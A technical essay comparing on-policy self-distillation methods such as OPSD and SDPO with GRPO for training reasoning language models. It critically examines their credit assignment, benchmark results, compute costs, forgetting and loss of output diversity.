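The most doubtful of the three premises is that the reference solution represents successful solutions in general. Suppose the student gives branches A and B a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. A then scores ln(0.9/0.5), or +0.59, and B scores ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61.

These numbers could arise because B is a mistake. If the student succeeds 90 percent of the time after A and 10 percent after B, its chance of success before the choice is 50 percent, and the ideal teacher would produce exactly these scores. But they could also arise when both branches work equally well. A might solve a quadratic equation by factoring and B by the quadratic formula. If the reference solution uses factoring, a teacher that has read it may expect factoring.

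| | B is a mistake | Both work, reference uses A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success after A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Chance of success after B | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Teacher's probabilities for A and B | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Scores of A and B | +0.59 and −1.61 | +0.59 and −1.61 |
| Scores from the ideal teacher | +0.59 and −1.61 | 0 and 0 |
| Average GRPO advantage of A and B | +0.8 and −0.8 | 0 and 0 |

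The scores don't distinguish a mistake from a different correct route. When both routes work equally well, following the teacher reduces the variety of the student's solutions but not its accuracy on this problem. When the teacher favors the route that works less well for the student, following it lowers accuracy. For example, suppose the student succeeds 60 percent of the time by factoring and 90 percent with the formula. Moving from an even split to the teacher's split of 90 percent factoring and 10 percent formula lowers the student's accuracy from 75 to 63 percent.

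An example from Hübotter and colleagues shows how closely the scores follow the context. The problem asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and Qwen3-8B writes one that includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in the prompt, the teacher gives only a few tokens low scores, and these mark the part that needs to change. The credit assignment is precise, but it locates a conflict with the feedback rather than a clear error, since the original answer was a reasonable reading of the request.

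Varying the reference would help separate mistakes from harmless differences in wording. Li and colleagues score a failed attempt using one of the student's own successful attempts, chosen at random, as the context. The scores stay near zero while the two attempts agree, spike at the first token where they differ, and fade over the next 10 to 15 tokens. That first difference may be the mistake, or it may be a harmless change of wording before the mistake. But if both wordings work equally well and the student uses them equally often, about half of the successful attempts will use each one, so the preference for either wording will cancel out over many draws. Li and colleagues show that, on average, this method trains the student toward the ideal teacher at the point where the attempts first differ.

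OPSD's reference solution is fixed, so there is no such averaging within a problem. Across problems, some of the solution writer's arbitrary choices may cancel out, but consistent habits will not. For instance, *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) finds that the score penalizes words of deliberation. The form of the reference also matters. *AVSD* (2026) points out that different versions of the same privileged information can promote or suppress the same token.

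Giving the teacher only the final answer would hide the route to the answer, but it would also remove most of the signal. An AIME answer is one of a thousand integers, so on average it can supply at most ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, of total mutual information. Li and colleagues note that this total is spread over about 500 tokens.

Under the ideal teacher, every correct attempt would have a higher total score than every wrong attempt at the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues tested how well real scores distinguish correct attempts from wrong ones. They averaged the token scores in each attempt and calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC was 0.505, no better than chance, on AIME 2025 with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. It was between 0.81 and 0.92 on biology questions with Qwen3-8B and the correct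 answer in the teacher's prompt.

The AIME scores come from comparing a helpful explanation with a misleading one, both written by another model, so they don't directly measure OPSD. The biology result may also depend heavily on the answer, since a teacher given the correct option can penalize a wrong one without evaluating the reasoning. Still, the gap between the two results is large enough to show that a formula resembling hindsight credit assignment doesn't guarantee useful credit.

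### The GRPO advantage in the same example

GRPO's advantage depends only on whether attempts succeed. In the table, it averages +0.8 for A and −0.8 for B when B is a mistake, and zero for both when the branches work equally well. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average update points toward a higher success rate, and in this sense the advantage is unbiased. The division changes how much each problem counts, and Hübotter and colleagues leave it out.

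A reward for the final answer doesn't identify which choice affected the result, so only a comparison over many attempts can show that a particular choice mattered. Most choices have small effects. If branch A succeeds 52 percent of the time and branch B 48 percent, it takes about 1,250 attempts through each branch before the difference is twice its standard error. The teacher scores the same choice after one attempt, but if the score reflects the route in the reference solution, more attempts with that reference will repeat the error instead of averaging it out.

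## The case for the informed teacher over an outcome reward

Supporters of the informed teacher argue that an outcome reward needs more attempts to reveal small differences than is practical in training, so a model may learn more from a less exact signal at every token. OPSD tests this argument cleanly because it uses no outcome reward.

### Why a known solution should help

Zhao and colleagues model the method on a person who fails a problem, reads the worked solution and finds the step that went wrong. They hypothesize that a solution is easier to explain than to find, but they test this only through the trained students' scores, which are indirect evidence of how well the teacher can interpret a solution.

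If the hypothesis is right, the older methods waste most of the value of a reference solution. GRPO uses only the final answer, to check the student's answer. Fine-tuning uses every line, but trains the student on text it didn't write. An informed teacher can use the whole derivation to assess the student's own attempt. A reward model that judges individual steps could do something similar, but Zhao and colleagues consider the labels it needs too expensive to collect at scale.

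The informed teacher can also give more feedback than an outcome reward. Eight right-or-wrong rewards carry at most eight bits of information, however long the attempts are. OPSD compares teacher and student at up to 1,024 positions. Even if only a small fraction of these comparisons are useful, they could provide much more than eight bits.

OPSD also needs only one attempt per problem, while GRPO needs a group, so the same number of attempts can cover eight times as many problems. These can include problems the student fails every time, although the teacher is most likely to misunderstand their solutions.

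### OPSD against fine-tuning and GRPO

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the mathematics problems from OpenThoughts. They compared OPSD with supervised fine-tuning on the same number of examples and with GRPO. All three methods used the same learning rate, batch size and kind of LoRA weights. Fine-tuning and OPSD ran for 100 updates and GRPO for up to 500.

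They tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 (the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament), with thinking mode on and twelve attempts per problem. The table gives the average of the three avg@12 scores, in percent. The last row is calculated from the scores they published for every 25th update.

| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
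| GRPO, peak | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| OPSD, after 100 updates | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| OPSD, peak | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| OPSD, best single checkpoint | 42.5 | 62.8 | 64.3 |

After 100 updates, OPSD had raised the smallest model's average by 5.4 points, while GRPO's peak was only 0.6 points above the starting model. OPSD's gains over the same number of updates were smaller for the larger models, at 0.2 points for 4B and 1.6 points for 8B, and GRPO's peak was higher in both cases.

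OPSD's peak scores look better partly because they take the best checkpoint for each test separately. At 8B, the AIME 2024 score comes from update 100 and the other two from update 75, so no single checkpoint reached the 64.8 average. The best one averaged 64.3, against 64.0 for GRPO's peak, and at 4B the gap is only 0.1 points, so the two methods roughly tie at both sizes. On HMMT 2025, the 8B model peaked at 46.7 percent with GRPO and 45.8 with OPSD, although Zhao and colleagues write that OPSD matches or exceeds GRPO in every setting.

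Fine-tuning on the reference solutions lowered the average score at every model size, by 1.3 to 2.6 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' concise style, which taught the models to write shorter answers at test time. OPSD used the same solutions without this drop. This is good evidence that, for models that already reason well, a solution is more useful in a teacher's prompt than as a text to imitate.

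### Batches without a gradient

During GRPO's training of the 1.7B model, more than half of the batches had no variation in reward by update 100, and accuracy stopped improving. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that all eight attempts get the same reward is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

At *p* = 0.5 this is less than 1 percent. It exceeds 50 percent only when the model solves the problem more than about 92 percent or less than about 8 percent of the time.

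Training pushes problems toward these extremes because GRPO raises the probability of successful attempts, so the attempts at a problem become more alike and increasingly succeed or fail together. Researchers call this entropy collapse, since entropy is the usual measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. Zhao and colleagues attribute GRPO's stagnation to it, as well as the decline in some of its scores later in training.

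Rewards within a group do not vary when every attempt succeeds or when every attempt fails, and the measurement does not separate the two cases. If most of these groups succeeded, the problems had become too easy, and a harder training set would have restored GRPO's signal. If most failed, OPSD's ability to learn from failed problems is a real advantage. The waste can also be reduced without a teacher. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards are all equal and keeps sampling until it has enough mixed ones.

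Li and colleagues compared all three methods on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, using base models that lacked the extensive reasoning training of the models above. Each method trained for 1,500 updates on mathematics and programming problems, with eight attempts per problem. On five tests at two model sizes, OPSD scored higher than GRPO in all ten comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.8 points. It also beat DAPO in all ten, but only by 0.1 to 0.8 points. Much of OPSD's lead over GRPO may therefore come from weaknesses in GRPO that a better outcome-reward method can fix.

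The teacher in this version of OPSD saw only the final answer. Li and colleagues also found that giving the teacher the answer to an AIME problem changed the log-probability it assigned to the student's tokens by only 0.039 on average. Oddly, training on such a weak signal beat GRPO by 2.8 points on both AIME tests at 8B, and the comparison doesn't explain why.

### What a shorter rollout saves

GRPO's eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens can total 128,000 tokens per problem, 125 times OPSD's maximum of 1,024. The number of attempts accounts for a factor of 8 and their length for almost 16. GRPO can't simply use shorter attempts, because most would stop before reaching an answer that the program could check. The actual saving depends on how long the attempts run. Zhao and colleagues put it at a factor of four to eight in an ICLR conference abstract.

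Robert and Qader conclude that OPSD's advantage lies in needing fewer updates, since each step takes 20.6 seconds, against 11.2 for GRPO. They credit the measurement to Li and colleagues. It is consistent with that group's own summary, which says their own method takes about a quarter more time per step than OPSD and a little over twice as much as GRPO.

But every method in that experiment drew eight attempts per problem with the same length limit, so the measurement shows what the teacher's scoring adds when all methods sample the same amount. It doesn't apply to OPSD as Zhao and colleagues ran it, with one short attempt per problem. Sampling is much slower than scoring, so skipping most of it saves far more time than the extra scoring pass takes. Robert and Qader themselves note that a complete OPSD run on the 1.7B model takes about fifteen minutes on four H100s, or one GPU-hour.

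### The same problems in the same order

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation* compares accuracy and training compute most directly. It trained Qwen3 models for 50 updates with either OPSD or GRPO, on the same problems in the same order. GRPO sampled eight attempts at each mathematics problem, with a limit of 24,576 tokens per attempt. The table gives avg@8 on four sets of competition problems, including AIME 2026, and the GPU-hours used for training.

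| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy before training | 34.0 | 62.3 | 64.1 |
| Accuracy after OPSD | 38.0 | 60.1 | 60.8 |
| Accuracy after GRPO | 37.1 | 62.8 | 63.4 |
| GPU-hours for OPSD | 0.66 | 1.13 | 2.18 |
| GPU-hours for GRPO | 114 | 172 | 280 |

The results for the smallest model strongly support the efficiency claim. OPSD improved accuracy by 4.0 points, compared with 3.1 for GRPO, and used about 1/170 of the computation. For the larger models, OPSD still used less than a hundredth of GRPO's computation, but it lowered accuracy by 2.2 points at 4B and 3.3 points at 8B.

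GRPO hardly changed the mean accuracy of the larger models either, despite using 280 GPU-hours. It did increase the share of problems that the 8B model solved at least once in eight attempts, from 78.3 to 82.5 percent, compared with 79.2 percent after OPSD. Fifty updates is also a short run for GRPO, which may need longer to be effective.

On programming problems, neither method changed the starting model's mean accuracy much. OPSD changed it by −1.3 points at 1.7B, −0.8 at 4B and +0.6 at 8B, and GRPO changed it by 0, +0.8 and −0.8 at the same sizes. OPSD again used between 1/94 and 1/35 as much computation as GRPO.

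In these OPSD runs, unlike the original ones, the student and teacher used the same thinking mode, which may account for some of the lost accuracy at the larger sizes. The comparison also gives both methods the same problems and number of updates, but not the same amount of computation. Running OPSD for much longer, which GRPO's compute budget would allow, probably wouldn't help. When *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* extended OPSD to 300 updates on two models, accuracy generally fell as training continued, while answers became longer.

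The methods also differ in how well they preserve the performance of a newly trained model. In another experiment in the same paper, fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning brought the 4B base model to 34.7 percent. Further training with GRPO left it at 33.7 percent, whereas OPSD reduced it to 2.0 percent. After OPSD, the average answer grew from 14,300 to 32,900 tokens, and the share of answers in the required format fell from 89 to 3 percent. Unlike OPSD, a reward for the correct final answer directly discourages this kind of failure, because an attempt without a readable answer gets no reward.

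### Longer traces and later tasks

*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scoring more of a model's text improves training. It used SDPO, in which the teacher sees feedback or a successful attempt. For models that write a long deliberation before their answer, it compared scoring only the answer with scoring the deliberation as well.

Scoring the deliberation helped when the student was trained to call software tools, but it lowered performance when the training was on mathematics or science. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of text. A tool call has a short, fixed format, so a teacher given a good answer can predict fairly well what each token should be. A long mathematical deliberation can take many routes and contains repeated checks and habits of style, most of which have little effect on the answer, but the teacher still scores them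 all. In the mathematics runs, scoring the deliberation also made responses longer and widened the gap between teacher and student.

The next table shows the accuracy of SDPO and GRPO on tasks outside the training domain, after training only on mathematics. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and ZebraLogic of logic puzzles.

| | AIME | GPQA | ZebraLogic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
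| Before training | 32.7 | 62.9 | 81.6 |
| GRPO | 44.7 | 62.8 | 80.8 |
| SDPO, frozen teacher | 56.4 | 58.7 | 74.5 |
| SDPO, moving-average teacher | 34.4 | 55.9 | 73.7 |

SDPO with a frozen teacher improved twice as much as GRPO on AIME but lost 4 points on GPQA and 7 on ZebraLogic, where GRPO lost less than one. Replacing the frozen teacher with a moving average of the student, which mixed in 5 percent of the student's weights at each update, removed almost all of the gain on AIME.

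This bears on continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) proposes self-distillation from demonstrations as a way to learn new skills while keeping old ones, partly because earlier studies had found that training on a model's own text reduces forgetting. Wang and colleagues, however, found that models trained with SDPO lost earlier skills when trained in turn on mathematics, science, tool use and programming. With a frozen teacher, SDPO reached 56.4 percent on mathematics after the first stage but only 34.4 percent after the last, and its accuracy on tool use fell to 9.9 percent. With the moving-average teacher, it collapsed to nearly zero after the third stage. GRPO improved more slowly but ended above the starting model in every category.

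Their theoretical explanation concerns how far training moves a model beyond what a higher success rate requires. Suppose a model solves a problem by factoring in 25 percent of its attempts and by the quadratic formula in another 25 percent, and fails in the other half. To succeed 80 percent of the time with the least possible change, it should use each method in 40 percent of its attempts. If the teacher favors factoring, the model might instead use factoring in 70 percent of its attempts and the formula in 10 percent. Its success rate would be the same, but its KL divergence from the original model would be 0.45 instead of 0.19.

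Wang and colleagues prove that this excess equals the divergence between the model that the teacher produces and the least-changed model with the same success rate. To conclude that the excess causes forgetting, they also assume that a larger divergence from the original model means more forgetting, a pattern found in earlier experiments. The proof compares the teacher's model with an ideal least-changed model, which GRPO may not find in practice.

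A more serious flaw in the experiments is that Wang and colleagues trained SDPO with ten times GRPO's learning rate and four times as many problems in each update. They took the learning rates from the original SDPO work, so the choice is reasonable for testing the methods as people would use them. But a higher learning rate would by itself make a model adapt faster and forget more. Their results are good evidence that this SDPO recipe causes more forgetting than this GRPO recipe, but they don't isolate the effect of per-token scores.

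### How much the scores can be trusted

Many of these differences are only a few points on very small tests. Robert and Qader cite evidence that the same model's score on a test like AIME can vary by as much as fifteen points between samples when only the random seed changes. Averaging over twelve attempts reduces this noise considerably. With thirty problems and twelve attempts at each, the standard error is at most 2.6 points for a single test score, 1.5 points for an average over three such tests, and 2.2 points for the difference between two such averages.

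By this standard, OPSD's 4.8-point lead over GRPO on the 1.7B model is probably more than sampling noise, while the differences at 4B and 8B could easily be due to chance. The calculation doesn't account for variation between training runs, so even the 1.7B lead would be more convincing if several runs reproduced it.

Choosing the best checkpoint inflates scores further. If four checkpoints are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the highest of the four scores averages about one standard error above the true value. That could add up to 2.7 points to a single test. OPSD's peak on the 8B model was only 3.0 points above the starting model, averaged over the three tests, so selection could account for a substantial part of that gain. GRPO's peak scores have the same problem. The score after a fixed number of updates is a better measure of what a user would get, if the researchers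 chose that number in advance.

Some models may also have seen the test problems. Robert and Qader report that parts of AIME 2024 appear in pre-training data, and that some models can complete half of its problem statements from memory while failing on tests published after their training data ends. This is a reason to discount AIME 2024 scores, but it doesn't explain all of the 1.7B model's improvement. After 100 updates with OPSD, that model had gained 5.7 points on AIME 2024, 4.4 on AIME 2025 and 6.1 on HMMT 2025, so its gain was not concentrated on the oldest test.

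Zhao and colleagues used only Qwen models. According to Robert and Qader, even random rewards can raise the mathematics scores of Qwen models, but not those of Llama or OLMo models, a difference they attribute to the models' earlier training. An improvement on Qwen is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the reference solutions, unless a control run with useless information in the teacher's prompt does not produce the same gain. Robert and Qader recommend running such a control and repeating the experiment on another family of models.

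Results outside the Qwen family are mixed. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* applied OPSD to two versions of OLMo-3-7B, with the full solution in the teacher's prompt and rollouts of up to 1,024 tokens. Mean accuracy on the four sets of competition problems rose by 1.3 points for the version trained to follow instructions and fell by 4.7 for the version trained to think at length. Two other reasoning models, Falcon-H1R-7B and MiMo-7B-RL, lost 0.4 and 11.3 points. With rollouts of 256 tokens, the instruction-following OLMo gained 3.4 points, but none of the three reasoning models improved at either length.

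## Informed teachers without a reference answer

Many tasks have no worked solution to put in the teacher's prompt, but self-distillation only needs text that makes the teacher's predictions better than the student's. Researchers have tried giving the teacher successful attempts from the same batch, error messages from failed programs, demonstrations, standing instructions, and another model's actions without its reasoning. A judge's written assessment could also work. Some of these texts are much less reliable than a reference solution.

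### How SDPO scores an attempt

In SDPO, as in GRPO, the student attempts each question several times. The teacher's prompt starts with the question and ends with an instruction to solve it correctly. What comes between depends on how the attempts turned out:

- If the attempt failed but another one succeeded, the prompt presents the successful attempt as the correct solution.
- If every attempt failed, the prompt contains whatever the environment returned, such as a division-by-zero error and the input that caused it.
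- If the attempt succeeded, the prompt presents that same attempt as the correct solution.

A model can easily predict text already in its prompt, so a successful attempt should get mostly positive scores. If every attempt fails and the environment returns only a zero, the teacher's prompt contains no extra information, and SDPO has no more training signal than GRPO.

The prompt leaves out the student's failed attempt. When Hübotter and colleagues included it, the teacher tended to repeat it. With the attempt in the prompt, 30 percent of the programs the teacher wrote produced the same output as the student's original, compared with 10 percent without it.

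The basic loss is the reverse KL from student to teacher, summed over the tokens of the attempt. To save memory, the program compares only the student's 100 or so most likely tokens at each position and combines the rest into one entry. In practice, Hübotter and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which they found more stable. For attempt *i* at question *x*, with feedback *f*ᵢ and prefix *h*, the advantages under the two methods are

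$$A^{\text{GRPO}}_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G), \qquad A^{\text{SDPO}}_i(v) = \log\frac{P(v \mid x, f_i, h)}{P(v \mid x, h)}$$

The SDPO advantage is OPSD's per-token score with feedback in place of the reference solution. SDPO computes it for every next token *v* that it compares, not only the one the student wrote.

At each update, the averaged teacher's weights move 1 percent of the way toward the student's. On programming problems, this version reached 49.3 percent accuracy, compared with 48.8 for a frozen teacher and 36.1 for a teacher with the student's current weights, whose training eventually diverged. Mixing the predictions of the current and initial teachers gave 50.6 percent. Hübotter and colleagues conclude that the teacher benefits from what the student learns, but the standard errors are as large as 0.9 points, so the small lead over the frozen teacher is weak evidence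 for this. The evidence that the teacher mustn't follow the student too closely is much stronger.

### Science questions and tool use

The first experiment used undergraduate science questions and a task that required choosing the right call to a software tool. The environment indicated only whether an attempt was right or wrong, so the teacher's extra information came entirely from successful attempts. Hübotter and colleagues trained two models for five hours with each method, SDPO and a tuned version of GRPO, and recorded the highest avg@16 during training. They reported overall accuracy of 70.2 percent for SDPO and 66.6 percent for GRPO.

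| | Chemistry | Physics | Biology | Materials | Tool use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 74.5 | 72.7 | 59.9 | 77.1 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, SDPO | 80.9 | 75.6 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 68.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B, GRPO | 56.7 | 63.3 | 55.8 | 75.0 | 65.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, SDPO | 80.0 | 66.1 | 52.8 | 79.1 | 62.1 |

About nine-tenths of SDPO's lead comes from chemistry. On the other four tasks, the lead averages only 0.4 points, and GRPO beat SDPO on biology with both models. The chemistry result with OLMo is still impressive, because SDPO matched GRPO's five-hour accuracy in 50 minutes and ended 23 points ahead.

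SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average, and one-eleventh as long for OLMo on chemistry. In one example, the models had to choose a molecule's distribution coefficient from four values. The GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including 25 instances of "Wait", repeated one calculation four times and chose the wrong value. The SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens, but its answer reads more like an educated guess than a derivation. It gave a typical range of 2 to 3 for such molecules, and only one option fell within that range. Short answers of this kind may be enough for multiple-choice science, but Wang and colleagues found that in mathematics, scoring the model's deliberation with SDPO lowered performance.

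### Error messages from failed programs

The second experiment used 131 contest programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6 and gave the teacher error messages and failed tests as well as successful attempts. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9 to 48.8 percent, while GRPO raised it to 41.2 percent. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

Hübotter and colleagues took the training feedback from a random half of the tests they used to measure accuracy. They appear to have split the tests rather than the problems, so the scores may partly reflect how well the model learned these particular problems. Both methods could learn the problems in this way, so the comparison between them is still fair, but it is weaker evidence of how they would perform on new problems.

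Hübotter and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from the richer feedback or from scoring each token separately. They averaged SDPO's scores over each attempt and gave every token in it the same score, as GRPO does. This version still beat GRPO, although the full version did better. Some of SDPO's advantage over GRPO therefore comes from the information in the feedback, not from assigning credit to particular tokens.

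They also varied the teacher's input. The table gives the accuracy of the teacher's own answers before training and the student's accuracy after up to 60 updates.

| Teacher's extra context | Teacher before training | Student after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program output only | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| Successful attempts only | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the student's own attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

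Giving the teacher program output as well as successful attempts hardly improved its own answers, but it raised the student's accuracy by 5.7 points. One likely reason is that error messages are available even for problems that no attempt has solved. The teacher may still fail to solve such a problem after seeing the error message, but give lower probability to the line that caused the error. If so, a teacher's accuracy at writing answers is a poor guide to how well it scores the student's answers.

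### Which models benefit

SDPO needs a model that can use feedback in its prompt. It beat GRPO by a small margin with the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and by a much larger margin with the 8-billion-parameter model. With the older Qwen2.5 models, SDPO did better than GRPO at 7 billion parameters but worse at 1.5 billion. Hübotter and colleagues suggest that the ability to judge an attempt in hindsight emerges as models grow, but they tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

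OPSD showed the opposite pattern in mathematics, where the smallest model gained most. Its larger students already averaged over 60 percent before training, while the 8B model in the programming experiment started below 28 percent. The benefit may therefore depend on both how much the student has left to learn and how well the teacher uses its context.

### Training on one hard problem

The third experiment trained the model on a single programming problem until it found a solution. An outcome reward is useless here because it gives no signal until the first success, when the search ends. SDPO can use the error message from each failure to update the model.

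Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on nine very hard problems, for which Qwen3-8B has less than a 3 percent chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts. They compared it with repeated sampling from the unchanged model and with a conversation that kept earlier feedback in the prompt. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2 percent of cases, compared with 41.5 percent for repeated sampling and 35.6 percent for the conversation. To reach a 22 percent chance of success, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as either alternative. On 19 hard problems chosen with a looser cutoff, it reached a 67 percent chance with about 2.4 times fewer attempts.

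With so few problems, the 11.7-point lead over repeated sampling amounts to about one problem. The initial teacher's results are more informative. Even with feedback in its prompt, it solved almost every problem at most 1 percent of the time. Yet after 321 attempts and 20 updates, SDPO solved one problem that neither alternative solved. Error messages can therefore help a model make progress on a problem that it can't yet solve even with those messages in its prompt.

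### Demonstrations of new skills

For many skills, a developer has examples of good answers but no program to check new ones. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* puts such an example in the teacher's prompt, followed by an instruction to answer "with a response of your own, including the thinking process". The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. The paper's derivation uses the reverse KL, but the forward KL worked best in practice.

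The method assumes that a model with a demonstration in its prompt behaves like the best policy that is still close to the current student. Under this assumption, the per-token scores add up to a reward for the whole answer, and training on them amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward inferred from the demonstration.

The researchers checked this assumption with Qwen2.5-7B on tool use. The model solved 42 percent of the tasks without a demonstration and all of them with one. They also read 50 of the teacher's chains of reasoning and found all of them valid. This is better evidence than the perfect score, because each demonstration was for the same task and so contained a correct tool call that the model could copy. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations, so matching the teacher requires a smaller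 change than fine-tuning makes.

The main experiment trained one model on three skills in turn. The self-distilled model kept its earlier skills while it learned new ones, whereas the fine-tuned model lost each skill when training moved to the next. Wang and colleagues found that SDPO forgot earlier skills, but they compared it with GRPO, which also trains on the student's own text. Both findings could hold if self-distillation forgets less than fine-tuning but more than GRPO. However, Hübotter and colleagues report a smaller drop with SDPO than with GRPO. After a single round of training on programming, the average score on unrelated tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO.

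### Instructions and notes

Unlike a reference solution to a single problem, a standing instruction applies to every input. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines context distillation with on-policy distillation, using a frozen teacher and the reverse KL over the student's 256 most likely tokens.

Ye and colleagues tested two kinds of context. One was a long system prompt that other researchers had optimized for medical questions or for recognizing unsafe statements. The other was a set of notes that the model wrote for itself. It worked through thirty problems without seeing the answers and wrote down general lessons after each one. For the table below, they tried many sets of notes on held-out problems and kept the best. Frozen Lake and Sokoban are small grid puzzles whose rules the model must partly work out. The medical column is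 for Llama-3.2-3B and the others are for Qwen3 models.

| | Mathematics | Frozen Lake | Sokoban | Medical questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra context | 75.0 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 59.4 |
| Context in the prompt | 79.0 | 31.4 | 48.4 | 66.4 |
| Older context distillation | 79.5 | 35.2 | 51.6 | 71.0 |
| On-policy context distillation | 80.9 | 38.3 | 53.9 | 76.3 |

The trained student did better without the context than the original model did with it. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the extra problems the student practiced on. The advantage over older context distillation is less certain. On each grid puzzle, it is three or four games out of 128. In the experiments with notes, Ye and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy, which inflates the scores.

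Freezing the teacher mattered much more. Accuracy on Sokoban was 53.9 percent with a frozen teacher, but 18.8 percent when the teacher shared the student's changing weights. This agrees with the collapse of SDPO's unregularized teacher, so the danger of letting the teacher change with the student doesn't depend on what information the teacher is given.

In all these methods, the developer decides what the teacher reads. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained a separate network to make that choice. It compresses successful attempts at similar tasks into a short series of vectors, which enter the teacher's prompt in place of words. The network could reduce the loss by making its vectors uninformative, since the teacher would then agree with the student. An added constraint prevents this by requiring the teacher to favor the student's tokens in successful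 attempts and disfavor them in failed ones. Zhang and colleagues report better results than SDPO and OPSD on tool use and programming, but their constraint requires checking whether each attempt succeeded.

### Common solutions become more common

Successful attempts are a convenient substitute for reference solutions, but they are not a neutral sample of the ways to solve a problem. A method that the student uses often will appear more often in the teacher's prompt, where it makes similar attempts more probable. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, analyzed this effect for a reverse-KL loss and a frozen teacher. If π₀ is the starting model and *d* a randomly drawn demonstration, the best possible student gives an answer *y* a probability proportional to

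$$\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_d\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid d)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]\right)$$

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The quantity in square brackets is the total of the per-token scores. With an outcome reward and the same kind of penalty, the reward takes the place of this average, so all correct answers get the same boost and keep their relative probabilities.

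Suppose the student solves a problem by factoring twice as often as by the quadratic formula, and a demonstration of either method triples that method's odds against the other. Two-thirds of the demonstrations then use factoring. Without a penalty, the average change in the log-odds of factoring is (2/3 − 1/3) ln 3, or 0.37, which raises the ratio of factoring to the quadratic formula from 2 to about 2.9. If the next demonstrations come from the updated student and have the same effect, the ratio rises to about 4.9. The effects cancel only if the student starts out using both methods equally often.

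Nicolicioiu and colleagues then used SDPO's code to repeat its science experiments, with one or three successful attempts as demonstrations for each answer. With three demonstrations, they averaged the losses from three separate teachers. The table gives accuracy averaged over four subjects.

| | Qwen3-8B, pass@1 | Qwen3-8B, pass@16 | OLMo-3-7B, pass@1 | OLMo-3-7B, pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
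| GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| SDPO, one demonstration | 72.7 | 78.7 | 69.1 | 75.5 |
| SDPO, three demonstrations | 73.4 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 75.3 |

SDPO did better than GRPO on a single attempt, but additional attempts helped it much less. With SDPO and one demonstration, fifteen more attempts solved another 6 percent of the questions for both Qwen and OLMo. With GRPO, they solved another 12 percent for Qwen and 22 percent for OLMo.

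Multiple-choice questions exaggerate this difference. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 99 percent chance of choosing the right one at least once in sixteen attempts. GRPO's higher pass@16 may therefore partly reflect inconsistent guesses rather than a wider range of valid solutions.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs with two targets and routes of different lengths. They then tested it on graphs with the routes to one target broken, so a model that could find only a few routes would often fail. The self-distilled model used the fewest kinds of route and almost never solved these graphs. A model trained using GRPO with a bonus for variety did much better.

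They also replaced the student's own successes with correct demonstrations from other models, but the student's answers still had little variety, even when the demonstrations were highly varied. Biased selection among the student's own successes therefore can't be the whole explanation, and collecting more varied demonstrations may not solve the problem. The loss of variety may not matter to a user who takes one answer to each question. It matters more when a program can check many attempts and keep a correct one, or when further training depends on the model finding new solutions.

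### When the feedback can be wrong

Unlike a program's error message, which records what happened when the program ran, a judge's written assessment, usually from another language model, may be mistaken. Hübotter and colleagues list such assessments among the kinds of feedback SDPO could use, but their main experiments rely on program output and verified attempts. They caution that a model may be unable to learn from misleading feedback, and leave tasks without a reliable check as an open question.

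An outcome reward from an unreliable judge is also noisy, but the noise affects only one number per attempt. If the judge reverses one verdict in five at random, correct attempts get an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2. GRPO training is slower with these rewards but still moves the model in the right direction on average. A written assessment affects the score of every token, and if it criticizes a correct step, the teacher may penalize that step's tokens.

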